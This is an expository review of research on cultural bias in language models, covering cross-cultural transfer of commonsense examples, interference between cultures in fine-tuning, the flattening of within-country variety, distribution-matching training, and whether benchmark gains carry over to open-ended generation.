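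Llama also improved more in the East Asian languages than in the South Asian ones. Its average CBS in grounded contexts fell by 31.8 points in Korean, Japanese and Chinese, but by only 17.1 in Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Both groups started with almost the same bias (39.8 and 38.8), so the starting point can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Llama learned less about South Asian items in pretraining, which would leave CoCoA with fewer associations to bring out.

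### Twelve examples from one Arab country

Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested transfer most directly, in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave models 12 examples from one Arab country and tested them on 13 Arab countries. The questions came from ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 hand-written statements on 12 topics, each with one correct continuation and two wrong ones. In one item, a mother likes to make a dessert as a good omen after a success, and the options are date cookies, beverages and khfaf, an Algerian doughnut.

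The team tested two multilingual models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and two Arabic-centred ones, ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B. The examples covered one topic each, and the models received them in one of two ways. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. DITTO, a variant of DPO that other researchers developed to teach a model a writing style, changes the weights:

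1. The model trains briefly to imitate the 12 examples.
2. It writes ten answers of its own to each example's prompt.
3. DPO trains it to prefer the human-written example to its own answers.
4. The updated model writes new answers after every ten training steps, and the comparisons continue.

DITTO pairs the human example with the model's latest answers in 70% of the comparisons and with answers from earlier rounds in 20%. The other 10% pair a newer answer with an older one and treat the newer one as better. This way, DITTO can turn a dozen examples into hundreds of training pairs without further human judgments.

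Almheiri and colleagues used two kinds of test. In the multiple-choice test, the model chooses a lettered option. The completion test has no letters, and the score depends on which continuation the model gives the highest probability. The table shows accuracy before training and the average change, in percentage points, over the 13 source countries.

| Model | Multiple choice, before | In-context examples | DITTO | Completion, before | In-context examples | DITTO |
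|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.65 | +17.65 | +17.56 | 32.89 | +2.88 | +0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.56 | +3.60 | +22.75 | 32.52 | +3.17 | +0.73 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.90 | −14.88 | +0.14 | 36.35 | +3.53 | −1.29 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.81 | +0.46 | +1.09 | 32.39 | +1.24 | +0.46 |

The gains were large only for the two multilingual models, and only on multiple choice. Almheiri and colleagues report that examples from one country improved these models' results for other countries by 10% on average. This average combines gains of about 15 points on multiple choice and less than 2 points on completion.

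In-context examples can also lower accuracy. ALLaM's multiple-choice accuracy fell whichever country the examples came from, by 5 points with Jordanian examples and 25 with Egyptian ones. The same examples improved its completion score, so the drop wasn't simply a loss of knowledge about Arab culture.

### Cultural knowledge or test technique?

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that the models developed a broader understanding of Arab culture, but the results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the examples mainly taught the models how to take the test.

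Gemma scored 34.56% on multiple choice, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. This score understates Gemma's knowledge of Arab culture. Before any tuning, the same model outscored Qwen on CARE's Arabic questions, which ask for written answers, but on multiple choice it was 17 points behind. The lettered options probably caused the low score, and a few worked examples can fix that.

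The scores after training also suggest that the examples helped the multilingual models, Qwen and Gemma, use knowledge they already had. Qwen reached 69% with either method, and Gemma reached 68% with DITTO and the Jordanian examples. Both Arabic-centred models, SILMA and ALLaM, had started at about 70%. If the examples had added knowledge, these two should have improved noticeably as well, but they didn't.

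The best check uses examples from outside the Arab world. The team gave Qwen and ALLaM 12 examples from the United States, or from one of two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua, and then tested the models on the Arab questions. They didn't repeat this with Gemma, which had the largest gain. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy.

| Source of examples | Qwen, in context | Qwen, DITTO | ALLaM, in context | ALLaM, DITTO |
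|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7 | 51.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3 | 69.2 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Aceh | 69.1 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 72.6 |
| Papua | 71.1 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| United States | 68.7 | 69.9 | 65.6 | 73.3 |

The foreign examples beat the Arab average in 8 of 12 cases and were never more than about 2 points behind. Almheiri and colleagues treat this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers well beyond the Arab world, and they note that 7 of the 12 American examples either didn't conflict with Arab values or weren't specific to the United States. But knowing Papuan customs can hardly help a model predict which dessert an Algerian mother would make, so the Papuan examples may help because they have the same format as the Arab ones.

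Several other results support this explanation:

- For Qwen with in-context examples, a country's own examples raised its multiple-choice score by 17.9 points on average, and another country's examples raised it by 17.6.
- Using 12 examples about food, instead of one on each topic, increased Gemma's average gain with DITTO from 22.75 to 27.67 points, although most of the test concerned other subjects.
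- Using 100 examples instead of 12 raised Qwen's gain with DITTO by less than 2 points.
- After Qwen trained on examples from the United Arab Emirates, a classifier could identify Emirati questions more easily from the model's internal states. The other countries were about as hard to identify as before, yet accuracy improved for all of them.

The completion test avoids the problem of lettered options, and its results weakly suggest real transfer. By the same comparison for Qwen, a country's own examples added 4.8 points and another country's added 2.7. With in-context examples, completion gains also tended to be slightly larger for countries closer to the source, with average correlations between distance and gain of −0.06 to −0.25. On multiple choice, distance made almost no difference. But the completion effects are small and the scores are close to chance, with the best average, ALLaM's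 with in-context examples, at 39.9%.

A stronger test would include examples with the same format but no cultural content, such as arithmetic questions. If these also raised Qwen's score to 69%, the cultural content would explain little of the gain.

### When a gain for one country is a loss for another

A model that gets better at handling ArabCulture's format can improve for every country at once, but on a survey question, moving closer to one country's answers may mean moving further from another's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026) describes an experiment that targeted people from one country at a time and also measured the effect on everyone else.

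The test used a single question from the World Values Survey: how important is God in your life, from 1 to 10? The researchers created 63 personas from combinations of country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They put the question to the model 100 times for each persona and compared the answers with those of real respondents, using

d = (1/9) Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, summed over k from 1 to 9.

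F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. The distance d is 0 if the people's answers and the model's answers have the same distribution, and 1 if everyone answers 1 and the model always answers 10. If half the people answer 1, the other half answer 10 and the model always answers 5, the two shares differ by 0.5 for every k from 1 to 9, so d is 0.5.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, each on the five personas it had matched worst. They used those groups' most common answers to survey questions unrelated to religion, so the models couldn't memorise the test answer. All five personas were American for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and Chinese for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The table shows the average change in distance, where a negative number is an improvement.

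| Personas | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Training on Americans raised Bielik's answers for everyone, which explains its results. The average survey answer was 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so the higher answers were more accurate for Slovaks but much too high for Chinese people. The training doesn't seem to have taught Bielik much about Americans, since its accuracy improved for six of the 12 other American personas and worsened for six. Qwen's results are stranger, because training on Chinese people made it less accurate about them, including four of the five in the training data, and more accurate about Americans.

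The 50% increase in distance for Chinese personas started from a low base. They had been Bielik's best match, with an average distance of 0.17, and ended at about 0.25, close to where the Slovak personas began. But the match was much worse for older Chinese personas. Bielik's five worst matches were all American before training and all Chinese people over 50 afterwards. The worst was for Chinese men over 65 with little education, at 0.44.

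Across the 58 personas outside Bielik's training data, the average distance rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese losses, so the average alone would have hidden both. One question and three countries are too few to establish how common such side effects are, but the result shows why a developer should check each untargeted country separately.

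### Adapters for countries outside the training data

A model may transfer what it learns more successfully if it knows which country each training example comes from. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *ZHYPER*, use this idea to produce adapters for countries with no training examples at all. Each adapter has the form

ΔW = A · diag(z) · B

ΔW is the change to one of the model's weight matrices. A and B are smaller matrices that all countries share. z is a list of eight numbers, and diag(z) is a matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each number strengthens or weakens one component of the shared change. A second network, called a hypernetwork, calculates z from a written description of a country. After training, a developer can obtain an adapter for a new country by writing a description of it.

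Abdalla and colleagues trained this system, Zhyper, with Mistral 7B as the underlying model, on questions and popular replies from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman and r/AskIndia, covering 14 countries. They tested it on CulturalBench, which has an easy version with four options per question and a hard version that turns each option into a true-or-false statement. The table shows percentages correct.

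| Method | Trained countries, easy | Trained countries, hard | Other countries, easy | Other countries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 35.0 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Role-play prompt | 64.3 | 32.8 | 63.9 | 29.6 |
| Country description in the prompt | 64.1 | 34.1 | 62.9 | 31.5 |
| One ordinary adapter for all countries | 66.2 | 28.3 | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| A separate adapter for each country | 67.6 | 31.8 | – | – |
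| Zhyper | 70.2 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 36.3 |

Zhyper improved on the original model by at least as much for countries outside its training data (13.9 points on the easy version and 5.8 on the hard one) as for those in it (11.5 and 5.4). Most of the gain on the easy version needs no training, since a role-play prompt alone added 10 points for countries outside the training data. The hard version is stronger evidence that training helps, because neither the ordinary adapter, which trained on the same countries, nor a description in the prompt came close to Zhyper. Its advantage there probably comes from combining training with a description.

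This is better evidence of transfer than the Arab experiment, but Zhyper is probably transferring a way of using a description. Reddit posts by Germans and Indians contain few facts about most other countries, so Zhyper must rely largely on what Mistral had already learned about them. It may therefore help least with the countries Mistral learned least about, and an average over all the other countries wouldn't show whether it does.

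Abdalla and colleagues also trained a version on whole regions and tested it on two regions left out of training. For North America, accuracy on the hard version rose from 40.8% to 53.4%, although a role-play prompt reached 50.0%. For Oceania, it fell from 34.6% to 33.7%. The researchers suggest that Oceania's culture is too different from those of the training regions. Chance is a simpler explanation. Judging by the scores, there were only about 26 questions on Oceania, so one answer changes the accuracy by almost 4 points.

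### Training on many cultures together

If transfer to new cultures is unreliable, a developer can still collect some data for each culture and train one model on all of it. The risk is interference, in which learning about one culture undoes what the model learned about another. For example, the model has to learn that the "OK" hand sign is friendly in the United States but offensive in Turkey.

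Guo and colleagues tested mixed data using CARE's preference pairs. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 675 pairs in Chinese and, separately, on 547 in Arabic. In each language, the pairs were all about the native culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. The number of pairs stayed the same, so the mixture couldn't score higher just by being larger. They report that foreign pairs alone lowered scores on the native culture, while the mixture gave the highest scores.

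It's less clear how much the mixture helped. The paper reports that scores out of 10 rose from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture, but it attributes the gains to mixing in one passage and to adding native pairs in another. Before any tuning, the model had scored 3.78 and 3.30, so the lower tuned score was a clear improvement for Chinese culture but a decline for Arab culture. Foreign examples may help a model learn where a custom stops applying, much as CoCoA's neutral sentences do, but the Chinese gain of 0.18 points on a 150-question test is too small to settle the question.

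*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, from February 2026, argues that interference is a serious problem. It compares models trained on survey answers from one country with models trained on answers from five. The table shows F1 scores, where higher is better. The detection scores are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over two tasks, such as spotting hate speech or spam. The knowledge scores are for Qwen 2.5 7B on CulturalBench. "Expanded" data adds generated variations of the survey questions.

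| Test | Survey data, own culture | Survey data, all five | Expanded data, own culture | Expanded data, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Arabic | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Detection, Bengali | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Detection, Chinese | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Detection, Spanish | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| Detection, Turkish | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Knowledge, China | 42.5 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
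| Knowledge, Germany | 45.5 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
| Knowledge, South Korea | 49.2 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Knowledge, Spain | 48.8 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Knowledge, Turkey | 50.1 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 49.3 |

Training on all five cultures lowered 11 of the 20 scores and raised nine. It lowered seven of the ten scores with the plain survey data, but raised six of ten with the expanded data. Interference between cultures is therefore possible but far from universal. The comparison may understate interference, because the combined datasets contained more examples, and the extra training could have offset some of it.

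The paper's remedy, CultureManager, trains a separate adapter for each culture. GPT-4o writes web search queries about a culture and turns the results into about 1,000 training examples in the format of the target tasks. The model first classifies each input text by culture, and the software then switches on the matching adapter. The classification was correct more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but less often for spam, which usually has little to do with culture.

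CultureManager beat all four versions in the table on nine of the ten tests. Its training data suited the tasks better, so separate adapters explain only part of its advantage. When the researchers instead trained one adapter on all of CultureManager's data, performance dropped by more than it had with the survey data. They attribute the larger drop to the variety of task formats, so some of the apparent conflict between cultures may come from differences between tasks, such as detecting spam and detecting threats.

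Separate adapters prevent one culture's training from either harming or helping another. CultureManager uses the original model for text that belongs to none of the trained cultures, so a user in Ethiopia gains nothing from the other cultures' adapters.

Lee and colleagues found that interference between languages can be mild. They trained a single CoCoA adapter for Llama on all ten languages, which lowered the average CBS in grounded contexts from 36.4 to 17.2. Ten separate adapters lowered it to 15.2, so the single adapter kept about 91% of the improvement. Its neutral score was worse, at 56.2 instead of 50.3. The single adapter used the default weights, and separate adapters with those weights score 53.5, which accounts for about half of the difference. The rest may be due to interference.

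The single adapter covered ten languages, but its task was easier than that number suggests because every comparison was between a local item and a Western one. CoCoA works mostly by making Western items less likely when a sentence contains a local cue, and the same rule would work equally well for Korean, Hindi and Arabic. An adapter could learn this rule without distinguishing non-Western cultures from one another. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how CoCoA behaves when it has to align several non-Western cultures at once. Testing this would require comparisons between those cultures, such as offering the model a Japanese drink in a sentence about Korea.

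## Does fitting a country's majority erase the variety within it?

Training a model to answer like a typical Indian instead of a typical American may replace a global default with a national one. Customs differ between Indian regions, and people in the same town disagree, yet much of the training described so far treats a country as one culture. This can cause cultural flattening, the loss of real variation between or within cultures in a model's answers. Giving the same neutral answers for every culture can also cause flattening, but here it comes from trying to match local people.

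### How scoring can reward the majority answer

Suppose a survey question has three options, and 50% of a country's people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. If p is the share of people who choose an option and q is the share of the model's answers that do, the chance that the model agrees with a randomly chosen person is

agreement = p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C

If 50% of a country's people answer A to a question, 30% answer B and 20% answer C, a model that always answers A agrees with 50% of people, while a model that reproduces the real split agrees with only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% on average. A score that measures agreement with individual people is therefore highest when the model always gives the most common answer, however small that answer's lead.

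If a chatbot knows only that a user is Jordanian and can give only one answer, the most common answer is the best guess, so choosing it isn't necessarily a fault. But that answer fails to match the views of the same half of the population every time, and a simulated opinion poll would leave those views out.

### Closer to people but less varied

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured this trade-off in six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used 80 World Values Survey respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, Tajikistan and the United States. The models received a demographic persona for each respondent and answered 31 of the survey's questions as that person.

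The study defines two scores from one measure of similarity, S:

alignment = average of S(model's answer as a person, that person's real answer)

diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as person i, model's answer as person j), where i and j are from different countries

On questions with n ordered options, S is 1 − |a − b|/(n − 1) for answers a and b. On other questions, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The study multiplies both scores by 100.

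The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the answers of 20 people per country. Alignment rose by about 2 to 12 points, but diversity fell below 11 in every model. The table also shows how often a model chose the most common human answer and how many different options it used per question.

| Model | Diversity, untuned | Diversity, tuned on 14 countries | Diversity, tuned without US and Australia | Most common answer chosen, untuned → 14 countries | Options used, untuned → 14 countries |
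|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
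| Real respondents | 37.9 | – | – | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The human score of 37.9 reflects disagreement within countries as well as differences between them. In the example with options A, B and C, two people picked at random would give different answers 62% of the time. The fall in diversity therefore combines lost differences between countries with lost disagreement between individuals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training anchors models to the majority's answer. Their figures support this only in part. After training, Qwen 2.5 gave nearly everyone the same answer to a given question, but it was the most common human answer only 56% of the time. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people answered "trust somewhat", while nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that this answer is a safe choice because it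 is close to most people's views. But "trust somewhat" would have scored higher even with partial credit for near misses.

Western training examples don't seem to cause the flattening. When training left out American and Australian respondents, diversity fell about as far, and in four of the six models it fell further. Leaving them out may also have hurt the Nigerian personas that models matched worst. Alignment for these personas fell in all six models when training excluded the two Western countries, but in only three when it included them.

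### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that flattening results from how neural networks learn. Training tends to find low-rank solutions, meaning ones that vary along few independent directions. On their account, pretraining has already used most of the available directions, so fine-tuning has to fit every culture into the few that remain. It keeps the strongest patterns and loses the weaker ones, which often belong to minorities.

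To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, combined the lists, and compared the combined lists from before and after training. In most cases, the tuned model kept fewer than 10% of the neurons on the original list, and the number of newly active neurons was less than half the number on that list.

This evidence is weak. A list of active neurons is only a rough stand-in for rank. A model that gives everyone the same answer might also use fewer neurons, whatever made its answers uniform, so the narrower activity could be a result of flattening rather than its cause. The researchers didn't change the rank to see whether diversity recovered, and they present the analysis as an interpretation, not causal proof.

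### Preference tuning and the spread within countries

*Aligned but Flattened* tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show whether preference tuning does the same. It also measured diversity only between people from different countries. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, addressed both gaps, with personas from 12 countries that described people's values, trust in others and religion as well as their age and sex. The main measure is the spread ratio:

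σ_r = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated this ratio separately for each country and question, then averaged the results. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means the model gives everyone in a country the same answer. The table shows the ratio for one 70-billion-parameter model at different stages of its training. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

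| Stage | Accuracy | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Tülu 3) | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, with more DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

General-purpose supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety and opened a gap between Western and other countries. The developer's DPO restored a little variety, and DPO on survey answers then removed more. After that last step, the model kept 87% of the real spread for Britain, 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria. The gap never exceeded 0.08 in versions of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, so it is not inevitable.

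Giving everyone each question's most common answer, without reading the personas, would be 52.6% accurate. Of the versions in the table, only the survey-tuned one did better.

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one best guess per persona, because people who fit the same description still disagree:

total variance = variance between descriptions + average variance among people who share a description

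A model that makes a single guess for each persona description can reproduce only the variance between descriptions. Ziaei estimates that even an ideal guesser would have a spread ratio of about 0.31. The tuned model fell below this for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so its guesses also failed to reflect differences that the personas did reveal. The test had only six questions, so the exact figure for any one country is uncertain.

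*Aligned but Flattened* always used a model's most probable answer, which could hide variety in the less probable ones. Ziaei checked this by having the survey-tuned Tülu model pick answers at random according to their probabilities. Only 3.7% of its answers changed, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so using only the most probable answers had hidden little variety.

Changing the reward made matters worse in one experiment with Qwen 3.5 9B. Each answer earned a reward equal to the share of people in that country who gave it. Although this reward uses the whole distribution of answers, the best strategy is again to give the most common one every time. The spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

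When Ziaei also sent 5% of the personas to an untuned model, Nigeria's spread ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36 on the part of the test data used for this check. Random errors would also increase the spread, but the overall distributions moved slightly closer to people's, so some of the added variety was real.

Not all lost variety is worth restoring. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the survey-tuned Tülu model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). This is a serious error when simulating a survey, but few developers would want a chatbot's advice to reflect the missing views.

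Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, found that differences between countries were flattened even when each country had its own model. They turned the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs, and used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. On nine cultural dimensions from a different survey, the tuned models were 16% to 28% closer to their target countries than the original model. But the five models resembled one another far more than the five countries do, and kept only about 18% of the real variation between countries, compared with 30% under supervised fine-tuning.

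The loss of variety within countries seems to occur mainly during training, not in the training data. The preference pairs preserved most of that variety, and a simple classifier using only the pairs could tell which of the five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Methods that discount extreme local judgments, as SCPO does, may add to the loss.

Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan whether a tuned model's answer or the original model's was more typical of values commonly held in their country. There was a 66% chance that they would pick the tuned model's answer. However, a model that exaggerated the national average could do well on that question.

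### Regional defaults within India

Models also have defaults within countries. For *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues asked five people from each of five Indian regions about everyday customs, and counted an answer as agreed in a region if at least four of the five gave it. The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. Every region had an agreed answer to 132 of the questions, but all five regions had the same answer to only 52 of those (39.4%).

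The team then gave 79 multiple-choice questions that named no region to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often the models chose each region's answer. An even spread would give each region about 20%.

| Region | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
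| West | 12.9–17.7% |

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the models' preference for Central and North India to the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text and of Hindi-language film. The preference may also partly reflect which customs are most widespread, as with the British and American options in DiSCo, because Central India's answers matched those of the North and the West more often than most pairs of regions matched each other. Five online participants per region are too few to establish a region's customs, but all eight models showed the same preference.

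Even when questions named the region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", only 13% to 21% of the answers the models wrote themselves were fully correct. Most of the rest were partly correct. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude, 89 included too much information, often about India in general, so strict scoring partly explains the low figures.

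People within a region also disagree. The eastern participants reached agreement on only 54% of the benchmark's questions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agree least when they judge situations from their own country, perhaps because they know more of the exceptions. Models could match the majority's choice without capturing how divided people were, and a benchmark with one correct answer per country can't detect that failure.

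Evidence of flattening is weaker in stories. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces in three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. A separate model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and software compared these lists to measure similarity. On average, the pieces were closer to authentic texts from their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66, where 1 is identical) than to texts from the other two (0.41 to 0.56).

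The models' pieces from different traditions were also fairly similar to one another, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66, which Rathore interprets as partial homogenisation. But without comparable scores for the authentic texts, it's unclear whether the models made the traditions more alike. All the prompts asked for pieces of about the same length, and Rathore ran no significance tests.

### Training on every answer, not just the top one

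The most direct remedy is to train a model on the full distribution of people's answers. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)), summed over every answer a

As before, p is the share of people who give an answer and q is the model's probability for it. D is 0 only when the two distributions match. In the 50/30/20 example, a model with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% agrees with 47.5% of people, compared with 38% for a model that reproduces the split. But the first model's divergence is 0.52 and the second's is 0, so the model that preserves the minority answers has the lower loss.

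Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested this with American opinion polls in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. The table shows the average distance between predicted and real distributions on questions that weren't in the training data.

| Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 0.173 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on each group's most common answer | 0.163 |
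| Llama 2 7B, trained on full distributions | 0.106 |
| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 |

Training on the most common answer barely helped, while training on the full distribution closed almost half of the gap to the human sample. Suh and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which can change each weight matrix along only eight independent directions, and the model still learned much more about the spread of opinion. This is evidence that low rank does not make flattening unavoidable, and the training objective seems to matter more.

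In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same loss to the World Values Survey. They trained on 46 countries and tested on new questions, new countries or both. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the average similarity between predicted and real distributions rose from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match.

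Most of that gain did not depend on the country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786. The model had mainly learned how answers vary among people in general, and its predictions still differed less between countries than real answers do. Training on distributions can therefore restore disagreement within a population while recovering little of the difference between populations.

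### Finer groups and more local detail

Another reply is to train on groups smaller than countries. Suh and colleagues trained a model on 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Muslims and people on low incomes, and its predictions improved for all of them. They improved by a similar amount for groups missing from the training data, including every age group. The trained model also placed people with similar levels of education closer together, as real survey answers do, while the untrained model did not.

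Nobody in these studies has trained a model on regional groups within India or Nigeria, where suitable surveys may be harder to find. Training on smaller groups is also not enough by itself to preserve variety. *Aligned but Flattened* and Ziaei's experiments both used descriptions of individual people, but the models still flattened the differences between them because each training example had a single correct answer.

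Adding local detail to the prompt needs no new training, but the results are mixed. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) describes 12 cases in which a local Indian custom differs from a more widespread one. In one, a man from a village in Uttar Pradesh asks whether he may marry a woman of his own caste from the same village. All five models tested approved, although local custom forbids marriage within the village.

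The researchers then had a language model identify the tradition and region in each case, and added a reminder to consider them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Case alone | With tradition and region |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 91.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.3 | 75.0 |

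Gemini's decline amounts to a single case, and its explanations improved. But the reminders made the test much easier. In a case about whether a marriage between an uncle and his niece was prohibited, the reminder told the model that such marriages take place in South India. Chhikara and colleagues point out that users often ask because they don't know the local custom, so they couldn't write such a reminder.

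In Rathore's study, adding details such as a hero's vow to protect cattle brought the Bengali pieces slightly closer to authentic texts but moved the Rajasthani and Tamil ones further away. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the similarity much more. The measurement may explain that drop, because Rathore used software trained mainly on English to compare the results with English translations.

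A prompt can also ask a model to estimate how a population's answers are distributed. Ziaei did this with GPT-4o and then drew answers from the estimated distribution, which restored variety on the question about domestic violence but lowered accuracy by 12 points. Accuracy can fall this much even if the model represents the population just as well as before. When people's answers split 50/30/20, reproducing that split instead of always giving the most common answer also lowers accuracy by 12 points.

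## Do better test scores mean less bias in open-ended use?

Most of the evidence on these debiasing methods comes from tests in which a model picks an option, completes a sentence or fills in a questionnaire. Chatbot users mostly ask for things like recipes, stories and advice, so they will notice a difference only if those answers improve.

### Looking up local facts

A model that lacks local knowledge can look it up. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this against a model's ordinary answers. One, knowledge-base grounding, uses a fixed collection of texts, which they built from four existing cultural datasets.

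1. A program turns the user's request into a query.
2. It retrieves the entries in the collection whose meaning is closest to the query.
3. In one version, the language model then discards any entries that aren't relevant.
4. The program adds the remaining entries to the prompt, and the model answers.

The second method, search grounding, uses a commercial Google service that turns the request into a web search and adds relevant text from the results to the prompt. The team tested knowledge-base grounding on Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, but could test search grounding only on Gemini.

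Search grounding gave Gemini its best scores on two multiple-choice tests, BLEnD (everyday facts) and NormAd (whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a given country). On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. One question was about the country's most popular sports team, and the options included "coffee" and "Real Madrid". Gemini chose Real Madrid without search but, with it, correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the football club Ethiopian Coffee. Knowledge-base grounding reached at most 62.9% on the Ethiopian questions, and its effect varied between models and tests. The knowledge base lacked many relevant facts, and about a quarter of the entries in one of its four sources were about the United States.

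Search also made Gemini more likely to stereotype. In another test, Gemini had to give the nationality of a person described only as "a fighter", choosing from four countries and "unsure". The right answer was always "unsure", but Gemini chose the stereotyped country considerably more often with search than without it.

The researchers then turned ten of the test questions into requests for stories set in each of ten countries, such as one about people of different ages eating together in Mexico. Nine people from each country rated the stories from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were. Neither method made a significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.83, meaning that differences at least this large would be common if the methods were equally good).

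Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from cultural fluency, the ability to write like someone who has lived in it. The distinction is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. When Gemini used search, it sometimes summarised what the story would contain instead of telling it, and raters marked those answers down. Knowledge-base grounding may have made little difference to the ratings because it added few facts.

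### The same topics with and without options

Recent models show a similar gap between choosing an answer and producing one. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in the SemEval series of language-software competitions. It used an extended version of BLEnD that covers 33 language-culture pairs. The organisers ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt as a baseline, and the table shows its accuracy in percent. All the multiple-choice questions were in English.

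| Place | Multiple choice | Short answers in English | Short answers in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 97.4 | 67.4 | 78.6 |
| Egypt | 94.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 |
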